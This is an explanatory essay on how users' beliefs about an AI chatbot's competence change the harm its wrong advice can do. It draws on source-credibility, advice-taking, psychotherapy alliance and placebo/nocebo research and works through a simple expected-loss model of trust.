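# How users' beliefs about an AI's competence change the harm its advice can do

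## How can a belief about an adviser change the harm its advice does?

People now routinely ask AI chatbots for advice on illness, money, work and private life, and some of that advice is wrong. How much harm a wrong answer does depends on both the answer and the user, who may believe it, check it, act on it or ignore it. Psychologists have known for decades that people respond differently to the same words depending on who they think is speaking. Research on psychotherapy has also linked how clients fare to what they expect of the treatment and what they think of the therapist. Working out whether a user's belief in an AI system's competence makes its bad advice more harmful requires evidence, which is hard to interpret without some arithmetic.

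Suppose Ruth and Daniel both have bad colds and are taking a hot-drink remedy that contains paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). Each asks the same chatbot whether it is safe to take ordinary paracetamol tablets as well. The chatbot wrongly tells them both that they can take a full dose of each because the two products work differently. Ruth thinks of the chatbot as something close to a doctor, so she takes both for four days and goes well over the daily limit, which can injure the liver. Daniel thinks of it as a quick way to get a guess, so he checks the remedy's ingredients, finds paracetamol listed, and doesn't take the tablets.

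If the chatbot had correctly warned against taking both, Ruth would have obeyed. Daniel might have ignored the warning if he had already thrown the box away. The belief that hurt Ruth when the advice was wrong would therefore protect her when it was right, so any account of the harm has to consider both cases. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable system can do harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

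### Competence, liking, trust and reliance

Ruth and Daniel differ in perceived competence, which is how able a user believes an adviser to be, whether or not the belief is true. Actual competence is how often the adviser is right on the kind of question being asked. Perceived competence can be higher or lower than actual competence. Even when the two match on average, they can differ on a single question, because a chatbot may be excellent at explaining how a painkiller works but poor at knowing what one brand of cold remedy contains.

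Liking an adviser is different from believing it competent, though the two are easy to confuse. *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 paper on chatbots' conversational style, builds on a theory from social psychology in which people judge others on warmth and competence. It cites findings that both perceptions predict trust in AI, warmth more strongly, and that the two overlap. Users who feel that a chatbot has adapted to them tend to rate it as both warm and competent. People may not know which of the two perceptions influences them. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants said they would choose an adviser mainly for competence, but then leaned towards advisers who had expressed positive feelings about them over advisers who were merely competent. So if an experimenter makes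 a chatbot friendlier and people follow its advice more, that alone doesn't show that perceived competence caused the increase.

Researchers use "trust" to mean both stated trust, which people report on a questionnaire, and reliance, which is what they do, such as taking the tablets or leaving them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI help and concluded that researchers cannot tell from trust scores whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Any harm to Ruth's liver depends on what she swallowed, so studies of harm should measure reliance. Perceived competence, liking and stated trust matter as possible causes of reliance.

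### Four routes from belief to harm

A high opinion of an adviser can make its bad advice more harmful in four ways. The user may give the advice more weight, check it less, ask the adviser higher-stakes questions, or feel better or worse because of their expectations alone.

A belief about an adviser can change how much weight people give its advice. In the classic demonstration, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students an article on whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription. The source named at the end was a medical journal for some students and a mass-circulation picture magazine for others. In an earlier survey, about 95% had called the journal trustworthy, compared with 6% for the magazine. The net share of students who moved towards the article's conclusion (those who moved towards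 it minus those who moved away) was 22.6% when the journal was named and 13.3% when the magazine was.

With about thirty readers on each side, that gap is seven people against four, which is weak evidence. The difference across all four topics in the experiment was more reliable, at 23.0% against 6.6%, although the less trusted writer did slightly better on one of them (the future of cinemas). The writer's name changed what readers accepted but had almost no effect on how much they learned, which was 3.36 facts out of four from one source and 3.26 from the other.

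Hovland and Weiss asked about trustworthiness, and one of their distrusted sources was *Pravda* writing on atomic submarines. American students in 1951 had reason to suspect that newspaper of bad motives more than of ignorance. The result is therefore about credibility, meaning how believable, expert and trustworthy a source seems, and not only about perceived competence. When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, the initial scepticism had faded, as the students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, so doubt at the moment of reading may not last. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of such studies, found that credible sources generally persuade more, but that high credibility becomes a liability under certain conditions.

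**Checking.** Daniel escaped harm because he looked at the box. If people who think well of a chatbot check less often, they will catch fewer of its errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them, and used a browser extension to record which other pages they opened. Those who trusted chatbots more consulted other sources less. Some participants checked everything and some checked nothing, more or less regardless of the question. But the researchers measured trust after the task, and people who have just accepted several answers without checking may report more trust to match what they did. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for verifying AI answers, raises the same problem. Acceptance and trust went together, but acceptance may have come first, and the paper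 suggests that each could reinforce the other.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no such link. Among 153 frequent chatbot users, the correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was 0.01, with a margin of error that rules out a moderate negative relationship but not a small one. After Pyae dropped five respondents who had given identical answers throughout, the correlation was −0.12, still not statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey measured each attitude with a single item, and most respondents were students in technical subjects reporting their own good habits. The browsing that Yazan and colleagues recorded deserves more weight, though it doesn't show which way the causation runs. Looking things up also doesn't guarantee a correction. In their experiment, people who consulted further AI sources were more accurate, but people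 who opened ordinary web pages were not.

Beliefs about a chatbot's competence can change the stakes of the questions people ask it. Someone who thinks of it as a toy asks about films, while someone who thinks of it as a physician asks about chest pain. Even if both follow its advice equally often, each error harms the second person more. The evidence for this is indirect. Kämmer and colleagues report that people seek out advisers with expertise and seek more advice when they are uncertain. These findings are at least consistent with people taking hard questions to whoever seems most able.

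Raising the stakes can also make people warier. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about obscure details in films and let them consult an AI. Participants consulted it on an average of 4.93 of six questions when each answer could win or lose ten cents, and 5.44 when no money was involved. In a follow-up that reminded participants of the money before every question, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. The studies did not vary how competent the AI seemed, and losing ten cents is far less serious than risking an overdose, so we don't know whether a strong belief in the adviser would overcome this caution.

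The remaining route is **expectation**, which can cause harm without the user making any decision. If Ruth reads that a tablet will make her dizzy and believes the source, she may feel dizzy for that reason alone. Clinicians call this a nocebo effect.

### How researchers measure advice-taking

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The difference between the judge's two answers shows how much the advice influenced the judge.

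When the answers are numbers, researchers express this movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a participant guesses that a cup of tea contains 40 milligrams of caffeine. The adviser says 80, and the participant settles on 60. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5, because the participant moved half of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means that the participant kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means that the participant adopted the advice. If the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero, so the experimenter can't calculate a weight. According to Kämmer and colleagues, people asked to estimate quantities move about a third of the way on average.

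The formula does not measure whether moving toward the advice made the estimate more accurate. If the cup in fact holds 45 milligrams, the participant began 5 off and ended 15 off, and the weight is still 0.5. A mean weight of one third could come from everyone moving a third of the way, or from one person in three adopting the advice fully while the others ignore it. For a dose of medicine, those are very different outcomes. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, re-analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised with it.

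Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot have no answer between yes and no. Ruth, for example, either takes the tablets or doesn't. The procedure for studying such choices has the same three steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. The counterpart of the weight of advice is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of times a user changed their answer to agree with the system, divided by the number of times the two had disagreed at first.

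The follow rate, the share of cases in which a user adopts the advice, can help us assess harm if we calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. The rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice is called discrimination, the extent to which a user follows good advice more readily than bad. A user who follows 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.1, or ten percentage points. Discrimination is zero for a user who follows all advice or none.

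How much overreliance a study finds depends on which cases it counts. If Ruth already believed that the two products were safe together, the chatbot failed to correct her mistake rather than causing it. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments used an older convention, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, including answers the person held from the start. Another ten used a convention from 2023 that counts only people whom the advice talked out of a correct answer. The stricter convention is closer to the ordinary meaning of overreliance, which is following wrong advice when one could have done better without it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with them.

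The judge-advisor system is an imperfect model of chatbot use. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected a first answer before showing the advice, but hardly anyone writes down a guess before asking a chatbot a question. Kämmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who had formed no estimate of their own ended up closer to the adviser's estimate than people who had, so the standard procedure probably understates how far chatbot users follow what they read. Participants in most advice experiments also receive advice whether they want it or not, on questions the experimenter picked. These experiments can show whether people give a trusted adviser's advice more weight and, if participants are free to look elsewhere, whether they check it less, but not whether they bring that adviser more dangerous questions.

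### When more trust helps and when it hurts

Let p be the share of an adviser's answers that are right. Let f_r be the user's follow rate on right answers and f_w the follow rate on wrong ones. Following a wrong answer costs the user H. Rejecting a right answer costs B, the benefit the user passes up. A wrong answer arrives with probability 1 − p, the user follows it with probability f_w, and the cost is H. A right answer arrives with probability p, the user rejects it with probability 1 − f_r, and the cost is B. Adding the two gives the average loss per question:

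expected loss = (1 − p) · f_w · H + p · (1 − f_r) · B

Now let the user come to think more highly of the adviser, so that both follow rates rise by the same amount, d. The first term grows by (1 − p) · d · H, because more wrong answers get through. The second shrinks by p · d · B, because the user throws away fewer right ones. The loss therefore changes by

d · [(1 − p)H − pB]

The sign of the bracket determines whether more trust raises or lowers the loss. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time and B is 1. If H, the harm from following a wrong answer, is 10, the bracket is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, and more trust lowers the loss. If H is 50, the bracket is 2.5 − 0.95 = 1.55, and more trust raises the loss. At H = 19 the bracket is zero, and the level of trust makes no difference.

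Suppose the user asks 200 questions, and the adviser gets 190 right and 10 wrong. Suppose also that a better opinion of the adviser raises the share of right answers the user follows from 0.7 to 0.9, and the share of wrong answers from 0.6 to 0.8. The user then follows eight wrong answers instead of six, and rejects 19 right answers instead of 57.

| Cost of following a wrong answer | User's opinion of the adviser | Harm from wrong advice | Loss from rejecting right advice | Total loss |
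|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lower | 60 | 57 | 117 |
| 10 | Higher | 80 | 19 | 99 |
| 50 | Lower | 300 | 57 | 357 |
| 50 | Higher | 400 | 19 | 419 |

The harm from bad advice rises by a third at both levels of severity. Trusting more still leaves the user better off overall when mistakes are less serious, but worse off when they are more serious. Evidence that belief in an adviser makes its bad advice more harmful therefore does not establish that the belief makes people worse off overall. The effect can also vary between questions to the same chatbot. A person may gain from trusting it about which cough sweets to buy and lose from trusting it about doses.

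The point at which more trust does more harm than good depends heavily on the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, that point comes when following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as ignoring a right one. At 99% accuracy, it has to do more than 99 times as much. Better systems therefore make trust beneficial on a wider range of questions, but a wrong answer about paracetamol harms Ruth just as much even if such answers are rare.

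The model makes several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It assumes that users follow advice either completely or not at all. It assumes that rejecting a wrong answer does no harm, though the user might go on to do something worse, and that rejecting a right answer always loses the full B, though the user might reach that answer unaided. It also uses one average H for all errors, which is misleading if an adviser's errors cluster where the stakes are high.

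The most important assumption is that belief raises both follow rates equally. Follow rates cannot go above 1, so a user who already accepts most right answers has little room to accept more. If a user's follow rates are 0.9 for right advice and 0.5 for wrong advice, a belief that triples the odds of following either kind raises the first rate to 0.96 and the second to 0.75. At an H of 10, an equal rise made the user better off, but this unequal rise makes the user slightly worse off.

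The four routes affect the formula differently. Giving the advice more weight raises both follow rates. Checking it less probably raises f_w more than f_r, because a competent check catches wrong answers and lets right ones stand. Asking riskier questions raises H but doesn't change the follow rates. A nocebo effect would need a separate term, because it harms the user without the user following any advice.

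### Why discrimination is the yardstick

A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has f_r equal to f_w. Under the formula, the only sensible policy for such a user is to always follow the advice when H is below the break-even point and never follow it when H is above. Raising or lowering trust only moves the user between these two extremes. To do better, the user has to follow right answers more often than wrong ones.

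Guo and colleagues make a similar separation in more general terms. They compare real decision-makers with an ideally rational one and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. (They measure discrimination loss in lost payoff, so it is related to f_r − f_w but not equal to it.) This explains how people in earlier experiments could do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, while making most of their errors by accepting its mistakes, which suggests too much. In the example with H at 10, a user who followed every answer would lose only by accepting mistakes, but would lose more by becoming uniformly more suspicious.

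The same test applies to anything meant to protect users, such as a warning label or a less confident tone. Suppose a warning lowers both follow rates by 0.2. Over 200 questions, it stops the user from following two wrong answers and makes the user reject 38 more right ones. With H at 10, that prevents a loss of 20 but causes a loss of 38. With H at 50, it prevents a loss of 100, so the warning reduces the total loss, but so would withdrawing the chatbot. If the warning instead lowers f_w by 0.2 and f_r by only 0.1, it causes a loss of 19 and reduces the total loss at both values of H, though by only one point when H is 10.

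A good mitigation must therefore lower f_w more than f_r. This distinguishes it from plain discouragement, and is what trust calibration means in practice, which is bringing a user's trust into line with how reliable the adviser is on the question at hand. When errors do little harm, even this may not be enough. With H at 10, f_w has to fall 1.9 times as much as f_r before the user gains anything. Discrimination, the difference between the two follow rates, can also make a bad result look good if it is reported alone. A user who follows 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice discriminates better than one who follows 90% and 80%, but ignores 70% of the right advice. Studies should report both follow rates alongside the difference.

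Experiments therefore need to include both correct and wrong advice, and many do not. If all the advice in a study is wrong, the study can measure only how often participants follow wrong advice (f_w). If a warning then lowers f_w, researchers cannot tell whether participants got better at judging the advice or just stopped listening.

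## What does therapy research show about expectancy, credibility and alliance?

Research on AI advice is recent, but psychotherapists have argued for decades about how much of their success comes from their patients' belief in them. Much of the argument rests on the finding that treatments built on quite different theories tend to work about equally well. Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg (2012) explain in *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* that this finding led some researchers to give more credit to what therapies share, such as patients' expectations, than to the techniques that distinguish them.

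The psychiatrist Jerome Frank had made a similar case in *Persuasion and Healing* in 1961. He argued that people come to therapy demoralised and recover partly because a healer they trust gives them hope. In his account, each therapy offers a "myth" that explains the problem and why the treatment should work, and a "ritual" made up of the activities that follow from that explanation. *Exploring the path of persisting dysfunctional expectations* attributes to Frank the strong claim that therapy works mainly by building positive expectations. Hope might even bring relief directly. *Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes* links this idea to the finding that depressive symptoms can fall substantially in the first few sessions, although a technique that works quickly would produce the same pattern.

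Equal results don't prove Frank right, since two treatments can work equally well for different reasons. But if he was right, some of a therapist's influence comes from the patient's belief in the explanation, so a therapist whose explanation is wrong could have that influence too.

### Counselling as persuasion

In 1968 the psychologist Stanley Strong described counselling as a form of social influence, drawing on research on attitude change such as Hovland and Weiss's antihistamine experiment. In his model, counsellors first get clients to see them as expert, attractive (roughly, likeable) and trustworthy, then use that standing to help clients change. Perceived expertness is close to perceived competence, so Strong's model is the closest therapy research comes to a theory of how a user's opinion of a chatbot affects its influence.

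Researchers tested the first half of the model more often than the second. In *Social Influence Research in Counseling*, Heppner and Claiborn (1989) reviewed 56 studies, most published after 1980. In 45, researchers examined what makes a counsellor seem expert, attractive or trustworthy. Only 31 included anything that could count as a measure of influence, and about half of those asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. In 37 of the 56, participants never spoke to a counsellor but read a transcript or played a recording, for about 12 minutes on average.

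Credentials and flattering introductions made counsellors seem more expert in these studies. So did smiling, nodding and leaning forward, which suggests that liking and perceived competence are as hard to separate in a counsellor as in a chatbot. Real clients gave high ratings almost at once. In one study, they scored their counsellors between 71 and 73 after a single session, on scales from 12 to 84. In another, a quarter of clients rated their counsellor very positively after one session but said they weren't quite sure yet. Heppner and Heesacker, who ran the second study in 1982, suggested that clients were at first responding partly to the role of professional helper. Two of the three studies that compared counsellors with different amounts of experience found no difference in how clients saw them.

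The evidence that these perceptions predict results is encouraging but limited. In a 1980 study by LaCrosse, clients' ratings of expertness after the first meeting accounted for 31% of the variation in how fully they later met their goals. Ratings of attractiveness (likability) and trustworthiness added only 2.8% and 1.3%. However, the three ratings overlap, and this kind of analysis attributes the variation they share to whichever rating is entered first, so these figures don't show that expertness matters ten times as much as likability.

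Two other studies in the review raise more doubt about Strong's model. Ruppel and Kaul found in 1982 that a trustworthy counsellor on videotape made people more willing to say they would follow some career-planning suggestions, but had no effect on whether they did. In a 1988 experiment, McNeill and Stoltenberg varied both the counsellor's credibility and the quality of the advice, and only the quality affected people's reactions. One theory in social psychology would explain this by saying that people who are willing and able to think about a message judge its arguments, while people who lack the motivation or ability rely more on cues such as who is speaking. Someone with a worrying symptom has plenty of motivation but may be unable to judge the medical argument, so McNeill and Stoltenberg's result may not apply to them.

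### How large are the links?

Later researchers measured outcome expectation, credibility and alliance separately. Outcome expectation is what patients believe a treatment will do for them, which they can form before meeting a therapist. *Promoting Treatment Credibility* (Coyne, Iles and colleagues, 2019) defines credibility as the patient's belief that a treatment is logical, suitable and effective for them. Patients need some contact with the treatment or the therapist to form this belief.

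Alliance is less about belief than expectancy and credibility are. The usual definition, from Edward Bordin, combines agreement on goals and tasks with a bond between client and therapist. In typical questionnaire items, clients report whether they and the therapist see the same problems as important and whether they respect each other. An earlier account by Lester Luborsky is closer to perceived competence, because it defines the first phase of alliance as the client's belief that the therapist is a powerful source of help.

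A good alliance also differs from deference. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reproduces part of a session in which an anxious client calls the therapist the expert and trusts him to show the way. The therapist thanks the client for his trust but says they need a common understanding of the situation. The client, slightly put out, asks whether the therapist is going to tell him what to do.

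In their meta-analysis, which pooled results from 295 independent samples and more than 30,000 clients, the correlation between alliance and outcome was r = .278. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one measure doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. Squaring r gives the variance explained, which is the share of the difference between clients' outcomes that we could predict from their alliance scores. Here it is about 8% (.278² = .077). "Explained" is a statistical term and doesn't mean that the alliance caused the difference.

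With a correlation of .278, about 59 of every 100 clients whose alliance scores are in the upper half would also be in the upper half for improvement, compared with 50 if there were no link. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Constantino and others found a correlation of .18 between patients' outcome expectations and their treatment outcomes across 81 samples, as cited by Vîslă, Constantino and Flückiger (2021) in *Predictors of Change in Patient Treatment Outcome Expectation During Cognitive-Behavioral Psychotherapy*. Coyne and colleagues found a correlation of .12 between treatment credibility and outcome among 1,504 patients. A later review, *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes*, found that treatment credibility correlated with outcome at .15 among 2,061 clients, and therapist credibility at .35.

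| Measure | Source | Samples or studies | r | Variance explained | Clients in the better half for outcome, per 100 in the upper half on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues (2018) | 295 | .278 | 8% | 59 |
| Outcome expectation | Constantino and others, cited by Vîslă and colleagues | 81 | .18 | 3% | 56 |
| Treatment credibility | Coyne and colleagues | 24 | .12 | 1% | 54 |
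| Treatment credibility | *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes* | 27 | .15 | 2% | 55 |
| Therapist credibility | *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes* | 9 | .35 | 12% | 61 |

Therapist credibility has the largest correlation and is the closest of these measures to perceived competence, but the estimate is imprecise. It comes from nine studies and 1,161 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from .18 to .51, so therapist credibility could explain anywhere from 3% to 26% of the variance. The percentages in the table can't be added together, because patients who expect more from therapy also tend to report a better alliance.

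The link between alliance and outcome may depend on how therapist and client meet, though distance alone doesn't seem to weaken it. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) found a correlation of .15 for therapy by video or telephone, across 34 samples and 4,862 people. Flückiger and colleagues had found .275 for internet-based therapy, almost the same as in person.

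### Do these beliefs cause improvement?

Nearly all the evidence linking patients' expectations to recovery is correlational, but writers on therapy often describe expectations as driving recovery. *Evaluation of a video-based Internet intervention as preparation for inpatient psychosomatic rehabilitation*, for example, repeats a claim that expectations determine 15% of the outcome. That would take a correlation of about .39, more than twice what the 2018 meta-analysis found. The bigger problem is the word "determine", which implies causation. Even randomised trials usually provide only correlational evidence about expectations. In one trial of psychological treatments for pain, according to *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes*, good results were more than twice as common among patients who began with positive expectations. This doesn't show that expectations caused the better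 results, because the trial randomised only the treatments.

A strong alliance could be a result of improvement rather than its cause. A client who already feels better by the fourth session has good reason to think well of the therapist. In the 2018 alliance meta-analysis, the correlation between alliance and outcome was .22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and .30 when they measured it near the end of therapy. We would expect this increase if improvement strengthens the alliance, but measurements taken close together in time also tend to be more strongly correlated.

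Patients also differ before therapy starts. Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Participant factors as correlates of patients' psychotherapy outcome expectation*, found that patients with more severe problems expected slightly less from therapy (r = −.13). If severe problems are also harder to treat, low expectations will correlate with poor outcomes even if they don't cause them. *Differences between persistent and episodic depression in processing novel positive information* makes the point that some pessimism is accurate in people with long-lasting depression, many of whom have already been through treatments that failed.

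The same client often rates both the alliance and the outcome, so a cheerful mood could raise both scores. That can't fully explain the correlation between them, because it was only slightly lower when outside observers rated the alliance (.22) than when clients did (.25).

An experiment could settle much of this, but Flückiger and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship with their therapist. Expectations are easier to manipulate. In 1964, Hoehn-Saric and colleagues interviewed some patients before therapy, describing what would happen and suggesting that they would benefit within four months. These patients attended more reliably and did better than patients who had no interview. But the interview also taught them how to behave in therapy, so raising their expectations may not have been what helped. A much later pilot trial added techniques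 for raising expectations to cognitive therapy for depression. The seven patients who received them improved faster at first than the seven who didn't, but the difference had disappeared by the end of treatment.

Without decisive experiments, researchers have tried to rule out the rival explanations statistically, for example by comparing patients with themselves. This removes fixed differences between patients, such as how ill they were to begin with. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 datasets covering 5,350 people over their first seven sessions. It tested whether patients who rated the alliance higher than they usually did after one session had milder symptoms than usual at the start of the next.

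Alliance and symptoms each predicted the other. When a patient's alliance rating was one standard deviation above that patient's own average, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower. When symptoms were one standard deviation above average before a session, the alliance rating afterwards was 0.148 standard deviations lower. These two figures aren't comparable, because about a week passed between the alliance rating and the next symptom score, but only about 50 minutes between the symptom score and the alliance rating that followed it. They therefore don't show that symptoms affect the alliance more than the alliance affects symptoms. The method also can't exclude events that affect both measures, such as a new job that makes a patient more appreciative of their therapist at one session and less depressed a week later.

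The other approach is to adjust for known differences between patients. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (2020), by Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, covered 60 samples with data on patients' characteristics at the start, what happened in treatment, or both. The correlation between alliance and outcome stayed between .23 and .31 with or without the adjustments. In the 2018 meta-analysis, a similar adjustment in 66 studies lowered the correlation from .25 to .22. These results are evidence against the idea that the alliance is only a by-product of starting severity or early improvement, though they can't rule out the influence of differences that nobody measured.

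Expectation seems to work partly through what patients do and how they get on with the therapist. *Treatment expectancies, patient alliance, and outcome* (2002) reanalysed data from 151 patients in a large American depression trial and found that the link between expectation and improvement was mediated by the patient's contribution to the alliance. Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg describe a study of anxious patients in which those with higher expectations did more of their therapy homework, and those who did more homework became less anxious. They also report evidence that the alliance affects expectation, because patients expected less from therapy after a breakdown in the relationship. Vîslă and colleagues, however, cite a session-by-session study in which expectation predicted later symptoms but symptoms didn't predict later expectation. This is some of the better evidence that expectation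 doesn't just reflect how well therapy is going.

Part of the alliance may form before therapy begins. According to *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet*, patients' alliance ratings change before the first meeting, and those changes predict how the alliance later develops. Since the therapist has not yet done anything, these ratings must reflect what patients expect of a therapist.

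Not every study finds that alliance links expectations to improvement. Irniger, Vetter and colleagues (2026), in *More optimistic treatment expectations are associated with better outcomes*, followed 50 patients with complex depression at a day clinic in Zurich. Patients with higher expectations reported a better alliance (a standardised coefficient of .34), but alliance was not significantly related to improvement (.10). The indirect effect of expectation through alliance, which is the product of these two coefficients, was .03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Patients who felt closer to their therapy group improved more, but they rated that closeness at the end of treatment, when they already knew how it had gone.

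This is weak evidence against a link between alliance and improvement. The simple correlation between the two was .14, and with 50 patients that is compatible with a true value from about −.14 to .40, which includes the .278 from the meta-analysis. The patients also had only two hours of individual therapy a week in a five-day programme, so there was less reason to expect one therapist to matter.

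A good alliance likely helps a little, and improvement likely strengthens the alliance in turn. Expectation probably helps too, partly by getting people to take part. The case for therapist credibility is the least certain because it rests on few studies.

### What the therapy studies leave unmeasured

All of this research concerns treatments that were meant to help. In the homework study, patients who expected more from therapy did more of what the therapist set, which in the terms used for AI advice is a higher follow rate on right advice. None of the homework was harmful, so the study has no follow rate on wrong advice, and we can't tell whether hopeful patients were more discriminating or just more obedient. The questionnaires have a similar gap. The four items on the expectation scale that Vîslă and colleagues used are all about whether therapy will help, and none are about whether it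 might do damage, although *Distinct positive and negative dimensions of psychotherapy treatment expectations* notes that patients often expect to improve and worry about getting worse at the same time.

Perceived expertness may make people follow bad advice as much as good advice. A strong alliance could work differently, because a client who has agreed the goals with the therapist and feels respected may find it easier to object to a bad suggestion. But it could also make objecting harder. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues warn that patients who see themselves as too friendly may report a strong alliance while keeping quiet about problems in the relationship. To find out which happens, researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice as well as the client's opinion of the therapist.

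## Does a credible helper make harmful suggestions more harmful?

If trusting a helper makes good suggestions work better, it seems to follow that it also makes bad ones do more damage. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) describes a mechanism that would have this result. Patients regard a doctor who seems competent as a better source of medical information, so they are more likely to believe what she tells them about a treatment. This explanation doesn't depend on the news being good, so a patient who believes her when she promises relief should also believe her when she predicts pain.

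A person's expectations of a treatment, rather than its active content, can make them better (a placebo effect) or worse (a nocebo effect). Bierman, Weil and Dahmer (2024) argue in *Placebo and the law of identification* that a single law governs both effects, and that any explanation has to take account of who is speaking and how the patient regards them.

But a patient who believes in his doctor usually also believes that she will do him good, which may calm him even as her words alarm him. Few researchers have run the experiment needed to test the symmetry argument, which would vary both the suggestion and the credibility of the person making it to see whether a harmful suggestion does more harm when it comes from a more credible person.

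### The allergy cream experiment

*Harnessing the placebo effect* (Howe, Goyer and Crum, 2017) came closest to testing this. Its 164 healthy participants thought they had come for a study of food preferences and needed an allergy test first. A research assistant playing a doctor pricked each person's skin with histamine, which raises a small itchy bump called a wheal. She then applied a cream with no active ingredient and told some participants that it would reduce the reaction and others that it would worsen it.

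She also varied her manner. To seem competent, she spoke fluently, made no mistakes, dressed professionally and kept the room tidy. To seem incompetent, she wore a student doctor's badge and put the blood-pressure cuff on upside down. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the participant's name, sat close and made eye contact, in a room with posters of things like a red panda. To seem cold, she stared at her computer and never asked the participant's name. Each participant experienced one of the four combinations of competence and warmth, and all four took the same amount of time. In two other trials that Howe and colleagues review, the friendlier practitioner also spent much longer with each patient, so the effects of manner and time could not be separated.

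When the provider seemed both warm and competent, wheals shrank more in people who expected relief than in people who expected the cream to make things worse. When she seemed neither, the wheals kept growing at the same rate whatever she had said. When she seemed only competent or only warm, her words had a moderate effect either way.

The 2019 account concludes that warmth and competence moderated both placebo and nocebo responses. Jarrett (2017), in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent*, reports that the researchers had expected the warm, competent provider to strengthen the nocebo effect too, but found no evidence that she did. These statements can both be true because they refer to different comparisons. The 2017 paper's main result concerns the impact of expectations, which is the gap between people who heard good news and people who heard bad news.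 That gap can widen even if only one group changes.

As an invented example, suppose that with the cold, incompetent provider, wheals grow by 2 millimetres both in people promised relief and in people warned of a worse reaction. With the warm, competent provider, they grow by 1 millimetre in people promised relief and still by 2 in people warned of a worse reaction. The effect of expectations has risen from nothing to 1 millimetre, but the warning has done no extra harm. The published results fit this pattern. Bierman and colleagues report that people promised relief by the warm, competent provider had a clearly smaller reaction than average (p = 0.001).

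The experiment may have missed an effect of credibility on nocebo responses. Its two messages and four manners made eight groups of about 20 people each, which is too few to detect a modest effect. It also barely produced a nocebo effect. Bierman and colleagues note that people who heard the negative message had larger reactions than people who received no cream, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. There may therefore have been little for the provider's credibility to amplify.

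The provider's manner may also have had an effect separate from the message. Howe and colleagues suggest that warmth and competence can reduce a patient's stress and anxiety. If this made the skin reaction milder, it would add to the benefit of a positive message but offset some of the harm of a negative one. The results would then look lopsided even if participants believed both messages equally.

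### Nocebo effects and the person giving the warning

Nocebo effects can be sizeable. *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 130 experiments with an average effect of about half a standard deviation across outcomes such as pain and nausea. Nocebo effects can also weaken a drug's effect. *What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?* describes an experiment in which participants received a continuous infusion of remifentanil, a strong painkiller. Their pain increased when researchers told them the infusion had stopped, although it was still running.

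Much of the research concerns what clinicians say, and much less concerns who says it. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox*, a 2026 review, found that detailed warnings about side effects were associated with more reported symptoms, even among people taking a placebo, and that reassurance didn't always remove the fear. *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, a small trial, found that giving patients more information didn't cause nocebo effects, and suggested that future studies have a person of authority deliver the information.

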